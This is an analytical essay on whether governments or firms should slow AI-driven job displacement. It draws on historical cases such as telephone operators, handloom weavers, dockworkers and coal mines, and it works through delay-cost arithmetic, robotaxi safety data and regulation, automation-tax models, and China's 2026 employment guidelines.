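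Feigenbaum and Gross compared young women in the same cities before and after the switch to see how it affected later generations. The number working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Because so many women had held the job at some point, the change may have eliminated a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the generation most affected. Yet the share of women aged 16 to 25 in work hardly changed. Among young working women, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial jobs rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The youngest women more often went into restaurant work, which paid less.

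The finding on total employment is less certain than it looks, because the lost jobs had employed about 0.7 percent of all young women in the group, slightly less than the margin of error on the group's employment rate. The growth in other occupations is stronger evidence that most found work.

Employment did fall after the switch in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe. The machines and the sudden changeover were the same as elsewhere, but other employers were not hiring. AT&T installed fewer machines during the Depression because it was investing less, which probably kept some operators from losing their jobs at the worst time. If companies save their AI layoffs for recessions, workers will lose their jobs when new ones are hardest to find.

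Young women had other advantages in this period. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) point out in *Automation and the Future of Young Workers*, an earlier version of the study, that offices were hiring more women and girls were staying in school longer. They leave open whether the shock would have been worse without these trends. An operator who lost her job in Lawrence could, in principle, have done the same work in Lowell for another fourteen years. AI software, by contrast, can reach both cities on the same day, and secretarial work is now exposed to automation too.

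During the slow rollout, AT&T typically raised local rates when a city switched, citing the investment to justify the increase to regulators.

### Handloom weavers declined slowly and still suffered

British spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and the weavers who turned it into cloth by hand prospered. Their high pay attracted many farm laborers, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an early economic history. Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that high wages also made crude power looms profitable sooner, because each loom saved more in labor costs. Protection that raises workers' pay could likewise encourage firms to develop machines to replace them.

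Mill owners then decided how quickly to adopt power looms. Britain had a few thousand of them in 1813 and about 250,000 by 1850. The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from roughly 240,000 in the mid-1820s to about 40,000 in 1850, a decline of about 7 percent a year. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, uses the weavers' fate to challenge the idea that new machines automatically make workers better off.

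When a trade shrinks by 7 percent a year, retirements and departures can account for much of the decline, but only if few people join. Hand weaving was easy to learn, and poor families kept putting their children to it. Employers cut weavers' pay instead of laying them off, and the low pay kept hand weaving competitive for longer. The slow decline therefore left many weavers in poverty for decades.

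Machines did not cause all of the weavers' hardship. *The Industrial Revolution* points out that they were already in distress by 1813, when the power loom had barely spread. Too many people had entered the trade, and war had disrupted exports.

The weavers campaigned for legal protection, but Parliament rejected a minimum-wage bill in 1808. After a large strike ended in 1813 with strikers in jail, Parliament abolished the old powers to regulate wages. In the 1830s, it rejected a plan for local boards to set weavers' pay. A minimum wage alone might have hastened the end of hand weaving, because mill owners would have had more reason to buy power looms. Some campaigners proposed taxing power looms as well, nearly two centuries before Bill Gates proposed a robot tax.

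Officials eventually concluded that the best way to help weavers was to get them out of the trade, but *The Industrial Revolution* treats this as a task for individuals and charities more than for the state. Weavers also had trouble judging whether to leave, because as late as 1840 it was unclear whether machines would ever weave some fabrics.

### The dispute over the Engels' pause

British workers as a whole also gained little at first. In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per worker rose and the rate of profit doubled, but wages adjusted for prices stagnated and began to grow only after the middle of the century. Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, named this pattern after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

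Economic historians disagree about how long the pause lasted and whether there was much of one. The answer depends heavily on food prices and rents, which surviving records cover poorly. Charles Feinstein's wage series shows only small gains before the 1830s, while Gregory Clark's shows larger and earlier ones. Averages of men's daily wages also leave out changes in how many days people worked and what women and children earned.

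They also disagree about the cause. Allen emphasizes technology that increased the need for capital. Others point to rapid population growth, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs that kept bread expensive. Only Allen's explanation has much to do with automation.

Even if Allen is right, the pause does not show that slower mechanization would have helped. In his account, factory owners reinvested their high profits, and that investment eventually raised wages, so slowing mechanization might have delayed the increase. The pause is better evidence that workers can wait decades for a share of the gains when they have little bargaining power and no safety net.

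### Two ways of protecting dockworkers

In 1960, the longshore union on the American West Coast agreed to stop resisting machinery. For decades, its work rules had required employers to use more men than they needed. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the union gave up many of these rules, and for five and a half years employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund. Fully registered longshoremen got a promise of no layoffs and a weekly pay guarantee in case machines reduced their work. The fund also paid men to retire early.

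The agreement slowed the displacement of workers without slowing the adoption of machines. Productivity rose, and employers saved far more than they had paid into the fund. Cargo traffic also grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the union never had to use the pay guarantee and eventually shared out the unspent money.

The guarantees did not cover casual workers or partially registered men. By limiting new registrations, the union and the employers protected existing workers partly at the expense of people who wanted to join them. The peace broke down as shipping containers spread, and the longshoremen struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would pack the containers.

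Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme, introduced in 1947, gave unions and employers equal say over hiring and dismissal at most major ports. Employers could not dismiss a registered docker without the local board's consent. From 1972, when a firm closed, the remaining employers in the port had to take on its dockers. These rules gave dockers something close to a job for life and made shrinking ports more and more expensive to run.

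The scheme did not cover Felixstowe, an east coast port that had been too small to include in 1947. It handled containers in the late 1960s, while a union ban kept a new container terminal at Tilbury, near London, largely idle for about two years. Felixstowe became the country's biggest container port. The government abolished the scheme in 1989 and offered registered dockers up to £35,000 each to leave. By then about 9,000 remained, down from roughly 80,000 in the late 1940s.

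The American agreement had two advantages over the British scheme. It covered the whole coast, so a shipping company could not avoid it by using the next port, and it paid workers to give up old work rules instead of giving them a say over each dismissal. The British scheme was only one reason traffic moved to Felixstowe. The port was also close to the big continental ports, and more of Britain's trade was with Europe after it joined the Common Market in 1973. Unions still bargain over new technology, including AI, though few represent as large a share of their industry's workers as the longshoremen's union did.

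### Closing coal mines quickly and slowly

Coal mines closed mainly because oil, gas and imported coal were cheaper, not because machines had replaced the miners. The closures are still useful here because two similar countries closed their mines at very different speeds. The job numbers in the table are approximate.

| | Mining jobs | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1960 to 1970 | 600,000 to 300,000 | 7 percent |
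| Britain, 1984 to 1994 | 180,000 to under 20,000 | At least 20 percent |
| Germany, 1957 to 2007 | 600,000 to 33,000 | 6 percent |
| Germany, 2007 to 2018 | 33,000 to 4,000 | 17 percent |

Britain lost more mining jobs in the 1960s than in the decade after 1984, but the later closures did much more lasting harm. In the 1960s, national unemployment was around 2 percent, and many miners transferred to other pits or found factory work. In the mid-1980s, unemployment was above 10 percent, and the government defeated a year-long strike against closures. The economist Juan-Pablo Rud and colleagues estimate that British miners who lost their jobs also lost the equivalent of four to six years' pay over the following fifteen years. American men in the mass layoffs that Davis and von Wachter studied lost one to three years' pay over twenty years.

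The mining areas recovered slowly too. Christina Beatty, Stephen Fothergill and Ryan Powell found that by 2004, new jobs for men in the English and Welsh coalfields had replaced only about 60 percent of the coal jobs lost since 1981. Many former miners had moved onto sickness benefits and no longer counted as unemployed.

Germany merged most of the mines in the Ruhr, its main coal region, into a single company in 1968 and subsidized their coal for decades. In 2007, the government, the company and the union agreed to end the subsidies by 2018. Underground miners could stop work at about 50 and receive payments until their pensions began, while younger miners transferred or retrained. The company avoided compulsory layoffs even in the final decade, when jobs were disappearing almost as fast as in Britain after 1984. Early retirement can therefore partly substitute for slower job losses, if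 someone pays for it.

In the mid-2000s, Germany's coal subsidies cost about €2.5 billion a year for fewer than 40,000 jobs. That was more than €60,000 per job each year, much more than the average German worker earned. The government could have paid many miners their full wages to stay at home and bought cheaper coal abroad. Estimates of the total cost since the late 1950s are well over €100 billion.

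The slow decline also did less for young people than for miners. Mines hired few newcomers, and unemployment in the Ruhr was still well above the national average when the last pit closed. The subsidies may have delayed the region's recovery, because mining companies held on to land that new employers wanted. But no one can know whether the Ruhr would have done worse without them.

### Why the evidence on pace is weak

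A slow decline in jobs helped most where existing workers had a good way to leave and employers hired few new ones. German miners had early pensions, and West Coast longshoremen had retirement payments and growing trade. Many telephone operators left within a few years anyway. The weavers had none of these advantages, and their pay fell for decades. The decline of routine jobs since 1985 has also taken decades, and many workers still fared poorly.

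The pace of these transitions was not assigned at random, and workers had other advantages that might have helped them even if the change had been faster. AT&T first switched large and growing cities, where there were more jobs for displaced women. West Coast employers could afford guarantees because they expected large savings. Germany had money to spend and a tradition of giving unions a say in how companies are run.

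The telephone study comes closest to an experiment, because the timing of the switch was partly accidental. It mainly compares cities that switched with cities that did not, but it also allows a rough test of whether speed matters. Large cities switched exchange by exchange over several years, while small ones usually switched all at once, and young women's employment held up about equally well in both. This is mild evidence that a gradual change within a city makes little difference to newcomers. The test does not cover experienced operators, who had more to lose.

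The deliberate slowdowns also depended on one organization controlling most of the jobs. One company ran most of Germany's mines, and one employers' association represented the West Coast's shipping companies. Even AT&T, which was not trying to protect its operators, could plan each city's changeover years ahead. Millions of employers are now deciding how to use AI, and none can plan the pace for an entire occupation.

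## What delay costs

Slowing a technology delays its benefits as well as its harms. A rough comparison of the two needs only five numbers. With most plausible values, delaying an entire technology costs more than it saves workers. Slowing only the fastest part of the change costs far less than delaying all of it.

### Pricing a delay

Suppose a technology would permanently raise yearly output by 7 percent once displaced workers found other jobs, and a government delays it by three years.

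cost of delay = gain in output × years of delay = 7% × 3 = 21% of one year's output

This is before discounting. The total is the same if the technology spreads gradually, because the delay moves the whole path back by three years.

Suppose the technology displaces 10 percent of workers and waiting saves each of them a year's earnings. Workers as a group receive about 60 percent of output.

saving = share displaced × years of earnings saved × labor's share = 10% × 1 × 60% = 6% of one year's output

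The delay costs three and a half times what it saves. Other assumptions narrow the gap or reverse it.

| Assumptions | Cost of delay (% of a year's output) | Earnings saved (% of a year's output) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 21 | 6 |
| A one-year delay saves each worker just as much | 7 | 6 |
| The technology raises output by only 2 percent | 6 | 6 |
| It displaces 20 percent of workers, and waiting saves each of them two years' pay | 21 | 24 |
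| The same layoffs happen three years later | 21 | Close to 0 |

The saving per worker is the weakest number here, because many displaced workers later earn less and waiting does little to change that. If nothing else changes during the three-year delay, it mainly helps the roughly 7 percent of workers who reach retirement in that time. Levy Yeyati's break-even gains of 7 to 12 percent come from a fuller version of this comparison, but neither version accounts for falling behind rivals.

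### Smoothing the peak

A government could instead limit displacement only in the worst years. Suppose the same technology displaces 10 percent of the workforce over five years, and 2.5 percent of the workforce can find new jobs each year.

| Percent of the workforce | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced, no limit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Still waiting at year's end, no limit | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
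| Displaced, with a limit of 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

With the limit, nobody is left waiting. Automation is behind by 1.5 percent of the workforce at the end of year 3 and by 1 percent at the end of year 4. Each percentage point is worth 0.7 percent of output, so the limit costs 1.75 percent of a year's output, a twelfth of the cost of the three-year postponement. It saves 1.5 percent in lost pay. The limit breaks even if each year of waiting it prevents would also have done lasting harm worth two months' pay, which is a low threshold given what happens to people after layoffs.

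Postponing all deployment would cost 21 percent and leave just as many workers looking for jobs three years later, unless retraining had expanded in the meantime. To limit the pace of deployment instead, a government has to know roughly how many people can find work each year. If it sets the limit much too low, the result is a general delay.

### Measured benefits are still small

The most reliable evidence on AI's benefits comes from studies of particular jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and that less experienced staff gained the most. National effects are smaller because many people use AI little or not at all. In a survey from late 2024 by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, Americans who used generative AI at work said it saved them 5.4 percent of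 their hours, equal to about 1.4 percent of the hours worked by all workers, including those who didn't use it. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that users saved about 3 percent of their time, with almost no effect on pay or hours.

These measurements predate the AI agents of 2026, so they probably understate today's gains. But Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, believes that outside coding, AI labs have yet to build a product that meaningfully raises most white-collar workers' productivity (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). Ramp's spending data show business adoption of AI at 56.1 percent in August, up only 0.4 points in a month.

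Output figures leave out much of what people gain from free or cheap AI. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers averaged $98, which implies a benefit of about $97 billion in 2024, equivalent to 0.3 percent of national output. Delaying new models would put some of this benefit at risk, but limiting workplace automation would preserve most of it.

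### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Forecasts are much larger and vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an American economy in which AI takes over or assists a growing share of cognitive work. In the model, people who lose office, sales or professional jobs look for work mainly in other occupations, such as construction, and the difficulty of switching raises unemployment. The paper gives three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The first two rows below come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, and the third follows from them.

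| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | Up 1.6 percent | Up 8.3 percent | Up 32.4 percent |
| Labor's share of output | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Part of the extra output that goes to workers | About a fifth | About a tenth | None |

In the substantial scenario, AI displaces about 2.5 percent of all workers, whose combined pay is about 1.5 percent of output. If the gain in output lasted, postponing all deployment by a year would cost 8.3 percent of a year's output, so the delay would have to save each displaced worker more than five years' pay to break even. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model*. The delay would then have to save each of them almost four years' pay, which few delays could do.

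The model probably understates the harm to workers. It assumes that people who change occupation earn the going wage in their new one immediately, but studies of layoffs find something very different. It also leaves out recessions and the fall in spending when many people lose their incomes. Other omissions understate the benefits of AI. The scenarios assign no value to people's use of AI at home, exclude rapid advances in robotics and include only a small effect from faster research.

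Some outside economists who reviewed the work thought its extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others said its modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Nolan reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth over the next decade, which would require AI to spread through the economy far faster than past automation did.

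Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). A government unsure which scenario it faces can therefore learn a lot before it has to choose.

### Are driverless vehicles safer?

Driverless taxis make the trade-off more concrete because their main benefit can already be measured and it is clear whose jobs they threaten. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

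| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash counts come from mandatory federal reports, and it publishes the data for others to check. The injury rate for human drivers includes an adjustment for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The comparison doesn't cover driving on freeways or in snow.

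The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, read the federal reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample.

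The two comparisons make it very likely that Waymo's vehicles injure fewer people per mile on the streets where they operate. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. Driverless fleets can also fail in unfamiliar ways, since one software fault can affect every vehicle. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

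### Rules that keep a human driver

The United States has a little over 2 million heavy-truck drivers. App drivers are harder to count because many work part time. Robotaxis had less than 1 percent of the American rideshare market in 2025, and Goldman Sachs expects about 8 percent by 2030, so most driving jobs are not at immediate risk. Estimates of the eventual losses are rough. The Teamsters union sued California in August over new rules for driverless trucks. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gave the union's figure as 400,000 jobs, while *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (Carscoops, 2026) reported 200,000. California's legislature had earlier passed two bills requiring a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both.

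Minneapolis came close to requiring a person in every robotaxi. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a proposal for a licensed "safety monitor" with access to the controls, paid at least the minimum wage. Its sponsors cited safety and the jobs of gig workers. Waymo called it a "de facto ban". The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override him on a 7–5 vote in October (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). A monitor would keep one job per vehicle but remove the saving that makes a driverless taxi worth running, so the city might also have lost the safety benefit of driverless cars.

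Washington, DC, considered a bill that came closer to smoothing the transition for drivers. The revised version would have capped robotaxi fleets at 200 vehicles per company and 800 citywide, and given rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). Companies would have paid 7.5 cents a mile, and for three years a quarter of that revenue, after administrative costs, would have gone to retraining displaced drivers. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, roughly Waymo's current average, a full fleet of 800 would have raised about $3 million a year, with at most $750,000 going to retraining. That would cover a year of training for about 100 people at the typical cost under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Only new legislation could have raised the cap, so it might have become permanent. A council committee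 killed the bill on November 12, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026).

The governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision to legalize driverless taxis after opposition from labor groups, including a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

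India's resistance has been more openly about jobs. Its motor vehicle law is written for vehicles with a licensed human driver, and Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister, said in 2017 and again in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would put drivers out of work. More than 170,000 people die on India's roads each year, so refusing a safer technology could eventually result in many preventable deaths. For now the refusal probably does little harm, because Indian drivers are cheap to hire and nobody has shown that Waymo's results would carry over to Indian traffic.

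### A year without robotaxis

Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 200 million a year at that pace. If people had driven those 200 million miles at the human crash rates above, there would have been about 620 more injury crashes, about 40 of them serious. Earlier in the year, Waymo similarly estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. If its true safety advantage is half as large, the figures fall to about 310 injury crashes a year, about 20 of them serious.

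A full-time driver might cover 35,000 miles a year, so 200 million miles is work for about 5,700 people. That figure would be roughly 4,000 if each drove 50,000 miles, and 8,000 if each drove 25,000. At today's scale, a year's delay would therefore preserve about nine full-time jobs for that year per additional injury crash. A larger fleet would raise both totals but leave the ratio much the same.

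The US Department of Transportation values an average injury crash at roughly $300,000, so the extra crashes cost about $190 million. If the drivers earn $40,000 a year and would otherwise spend the year out of work, the delay saves them $230 million. If they would quickly find jobs that paid a quarter less, it saves them only $57 million. The comparison therefore depends mainly on how easily drivers find other work, and a city could make that easier without a ban.

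These estimates are uncertain in other ways. Robotaxis drive many miles with nobody aboard, so a per-mile comparison may overstate the benefit per trip. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is safer than a car. The estimates also leave out the value of cheaper or more convenient rides and the new jobs in cleaning and maintaining the vehicles.

### Who bears the costs

The people hurt by delay are often impossible to identify. Nobody knows which pedestrians a robotaxi would have spared or which patients would benefit from a later medical advance, while drivers know that their jobs are at risk and can organize. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers.

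In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total pay is about the same as it would be without AI, so owners of capital would bear almost all of the loss of output from a delay. But pay is 11.5 percent lower than without AI in office and professional work and 34 percent higher in other occupations, so a delay would protect the pay of workers such as accountants partly at the expense of raises for workers such as electricians.

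The effect on poorer countries depends on the kind of delay. AI advice could be worth most where doctors and teachers are scarce, and delaying a model's release worldwide would keep that advice from those places. A limit on automation in American offices would leave the advice available there and give call-center workers in India and the Philippines more time to adjust. After a delay, future workers would inherit a somewhat poorer economy and might find fewer entry-level openings.

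Rapid deployment harms fewer people than delay does, but it harms each of them more. Those people could in principle be compensated. In the substantial scenario, the extra output in 2030 is about $2.8 trillion, or roughly $700,000 for each displaced worker. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that fast growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". However, the winners from the China shock could also have compensated the losers, and they didn't.

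### Why the total is disputed

Adding up gains and losses in dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. The three-year delay that cost 21 percent and saved 6 would break even if a dollar mattered 3.5 times as much to displaced workers as to the people who would have gained. In 2023, the White House budget office allowed federal agencies to use such weights. Under its formula, a dollar counted 3.5 times as much for someone whose income was about two-fifths of another person's. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025. Critics of weighting say regulators should seek the largest total gain and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, but that approach compensates displaced workers only if the redistribution happens.

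Weighing injuries against jobs is harder still. Governments value preventing a death or injury largely by how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. Some people accept such figures for choosing between road designs but would not use them to decide whether saving a driver's job justifies a stranger's injury. Others think a government is more responsible for a harm it causes by banning a safer car than for one it fails to prevent, such as a layoff. Some hold it more responsible for the layoff, because the driver loses a livelihood while each passenger avoids only a small risk.

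## Would competitors defeat a slowdown?

A slowdown can fail if those who ignore it take business from those who follow it. Employers can lose customers to rivals, AI developers can lose users, and countries can lose work. A national law could stop local employers from undercutting each other without keeping work from going abroad.

### Ten firms that would all gain by waiting

Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for one of the ten. Each firm would save 30 by replacing its staff with AI. Its former workers would then spend 50 less, reducing sales at each of the ten firms by 5.

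| Other firms that automate | Change in profit if this firm holds back | Change in profit if it automates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Up 25 |
| Three | Down 15 | Up 10 |
| All nine | Down 45 | Down 20 |

Each firm is 25 better off automating, whatever the others do. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A single company that owned all ten firms would keep the workers.

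A promise to wait would be hard to keep. If seven firms waited while three automated, the seven would lose 15 each, which is still better than losing 20. But any of the seven could gain 25 by breaking the promise, and the others might not notice until they saw its prices.

A tax of 45 on each firm that automates would solve the problem, because each firm that automates does 45 of harm to the other nine. Automating would then leave a firm 20 worse off instead of 25 better off. A firm that could save more than 50 would still automate, as it should, since its saving would exceed the total lost sales.

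### The AI Layoff Trap

The ten firms are a simple case of a model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In its basic version, identical firms in one industry choose once how much work to automate. Wages are fixed, AI does each task exactly as well as a person, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The demand that each layoff destroys is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

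where w is the worker's pay, η is the share of lost pay that a new job or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. If s is the saving per automated task, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly tasks get harder to automate, then

share of work each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would maximize the firms' joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

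The gap between the two grows with the number of firms, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage.

For illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI costs 30 percent of a worker's pay, that workers spend half their income in the industry, and that displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. Replacing a worker then saves a firm 70 percent of that worker's pay and reduces demand in the industry by 35 percent of it, so firms as a group gain from some automation. With a very large number of competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group, and the excess wipes out the whole gain in profit.

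The paper tests six policies against this excess.

| Policy | Effect on excess automation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | None | It raises sales whether or not a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | None | It takes the same share of profit whatever a firm chooses |
| Profit-sharing with workers | Reduces it | Workers spend some of the profits in the industry, but rivals still bear part of the loss |
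| Retraining | Reduces it | Workers who find good new jobs keep spending |
| Voluntary agreement | Fails | Each firm gains by breaking it |
| Tax on each automated task | Removes it | The firm pays for the sales it costs its rivals |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only the automation tax works, but by their own equations, excess automation would disappear without a tax if displaced workers recovered all their pay. If those workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be the right policy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect neither outcome, given how much pay displaced workers have lost in the past. They also don't test a legal limit that applies to every firm, which is closer to what Anthropic says it would support once unemployment was high.

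### When is demand really lost?

A layoff can reduce spending by 50 only if the firm was paying at least 50 in wages. If the firm saves only 30, the AI must cost at least 20. As AI gets cheaper, the saving approaches the full wage, and a layoff cannot reduce spending by more than the wage. Every firm would therefore be better off with no automation only if AI is fairly expensive. If AI is cheap, firms may still automate too much, but as a group they gain from automating a lot.

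Owners spend or invest the money that firms save, and AI companies pay staff and suppliers. In the model, firms sell the same output at a lower price, so buyers gain part of what sellers lose. The paper's measure of profits and pay leaves out this gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers spend less across the economy. But the people who receive the savings also spend across the economy. Total demand falls only if those people spend less than the workers did and neither lower interest rates nor government spending makes up the difference.

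How long workers go without pay also matters. In a simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), 94 percent of dismissed workers eventually found another job, and their spending would partly recover when they did. In the United States, the loss of demand is probably small so far. The Stanford research institute SIEPR finds that unemployment has risen no faster among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.

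Even if no demand disappears, a firm can have good reason not to delay AI deployment alone, because rivals with lower costs can cut their prices. Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, says that an employer freezing deployment alone "is basically surrender" (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*). Her claim is too strong for firms whose customers care more about service than price, or whose AI projects save little. But price competition explains why many employers who would accept a common limit would not adopt one alone.

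### Could an AI developer hold back?

A developer that withheld a product to protect jobs would lose sales and might protect few jobs. Suppose one company has a system that can process insurance claims without staff, and its closest competitor is four months behind. If the company waits a year, insurers can buy the competitor's system after four months. The layoffs are delayed by only those four months, and the competitor has the market to itself for the next eight months. Insurers that reorganize their offices around the competitor's system may never switch to the first company's.

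Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download and run. They cannot take those copies back if they later decide that employers are adopting AI too fast.

Frontier developers could coordinate more easily than employers because there are few of them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development for safety reasons. He argued that companies were building systems faster than they could test or fully understand them. Dunham reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind voiced support within hours. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", so the government was not about to impose a common pace.

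When a developer delays a model for safety, that is weak evidence that it would delay one to protect workers. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose its customers' trust, and more testing may fix the fault. But a model that replaces staff may be doing what customers bought it for. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether concern about jobs had ever delayed a release, because companies don't have to explain their release dates. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy proposals depend on one developer holding back alone.

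### Work that can move and work that cannot

If one country limits automation, the effect depends on whether its customers can buy the same work from somewhere else.

| Type of work | Can it move? | Likely result of a limit in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Software, call centers, bookkeeping | Often, and quickly | Some of it goes abroad, where AI may do it |
| Manufacturing | Yes, but factories take years to build | Companies put new plants elsewhere |
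| Home care, haircuts, taxi rides | Hardly at all | The jobs stay, and customers pay more or buy less |
| Hospitals and banks | In part | Billing and claims work may leave, while face-to-face work stays |

Suppose a call center spends $10 per query with human staff, and a foreign contractor using AI charges $4. A law against automating the call center would protect its staff only until its clients switched to the contractor. The country would then lose the jobs, the profits and the tax on both. Care home residents, however, need help where they live. If the same staffing rule binds every care home in the country, none can undercut the others by replacing staff with AI.

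When a rule covers a smaller area, more kinds of work can move outside it. In Britain, regulated ports lost traffic to an unregulated one. But a city can regulate its taxis without losing passengers to the next city, so robotaxi rules are easier to sustain locally than rules for office software.

Much of the work most exposed to AI is office work, and a large share of it could in principle move abroad. But many American firms have kept their accountants and claims staff at home even though wages in India and the Philippines have been far lower for decades. Some of that work requires a local license, close contact with colleagues or knowledge of local rules. AI could reduce some of these requirements, but a limit on deployment that raised costs slightly would probably not push all of this work abroad.

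Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that an automation tax in one country could push adoption offshore. They suggest international coordination or a border adjustment like those in carbon policy, which charge importers for the emissions from making a product. Suppose a limit on automation means a domestic product costs 110 while a foreign one made with AI costs 90. A border tax of 20 would let the domestic producer compete at home, but its product would still cost 20 more everywhere else. The government could pay exporters the difference, but that might break trade rules on subsidies.

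Calculating the right charge would be difficult. Customs officials can estimate the emissions from a ton of steel, but they cannot tell from a finished translation how much of it a person wrote. Most services also never pass through customs.

Market-access rules avoid part of this problem by applying to everyone who sells in a country. A government could require every insurer it licenses to have a person decide each disputed claim, wherever the insurer has its offices. This could work for banks, insurers and hospitals, which already need permission to operate. The rule would not keep the job in the country, since the insurer could hire that person abroad. Market-access rules also would not help firms that sell mainly to customers abroad.

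### Would China wait?

China's government is pressing ahead with AI deployment, as opponents of a slowdown often say it would, but it has also begun to worry about the pace.

On October 23, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. Its General Office, which issued the text (国务院办公厅, 2026), told officials to prioritize AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. For labor-intensive industries, it called for "carefully managing the scope, pace, and intensity" of AI use, as translated by Yicai Global (*China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026).

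| Provision | Who should act | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Care over the scope, pace and intensity of AI use in labor-intensive industries | Officials | An instruction, with no limits or dates |
| Advance notice, help with finding new work and a "buffer period" before job losses | Employers | Encouragement only |
| Assessment of job risks when officials review AI projects that could cause large losses in fields with controlled entry | Officials | An instruction, with no threshold for a large loss |
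| Similar assessments in other fields | Officials | An instruction to act as local conditions suggest |
| Inclusion of AI in plans for preventing mass unemployment | Officials | An instruction |

The guidelines therefore direct officials but create no new legal duty for private employers. An explainer in a Beijing newspaper (新京报, *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？*, 2026) points out that they set no national length for the buffer period and no rate of pay during it. They also do not list the industries that need assessments. A legal analysis on a business news site (虎嗅网, *人工智能就业风险审查*, 2026) notes that there are no penalties, but expects that further rules in the next year or two could make assessments a real requirement.

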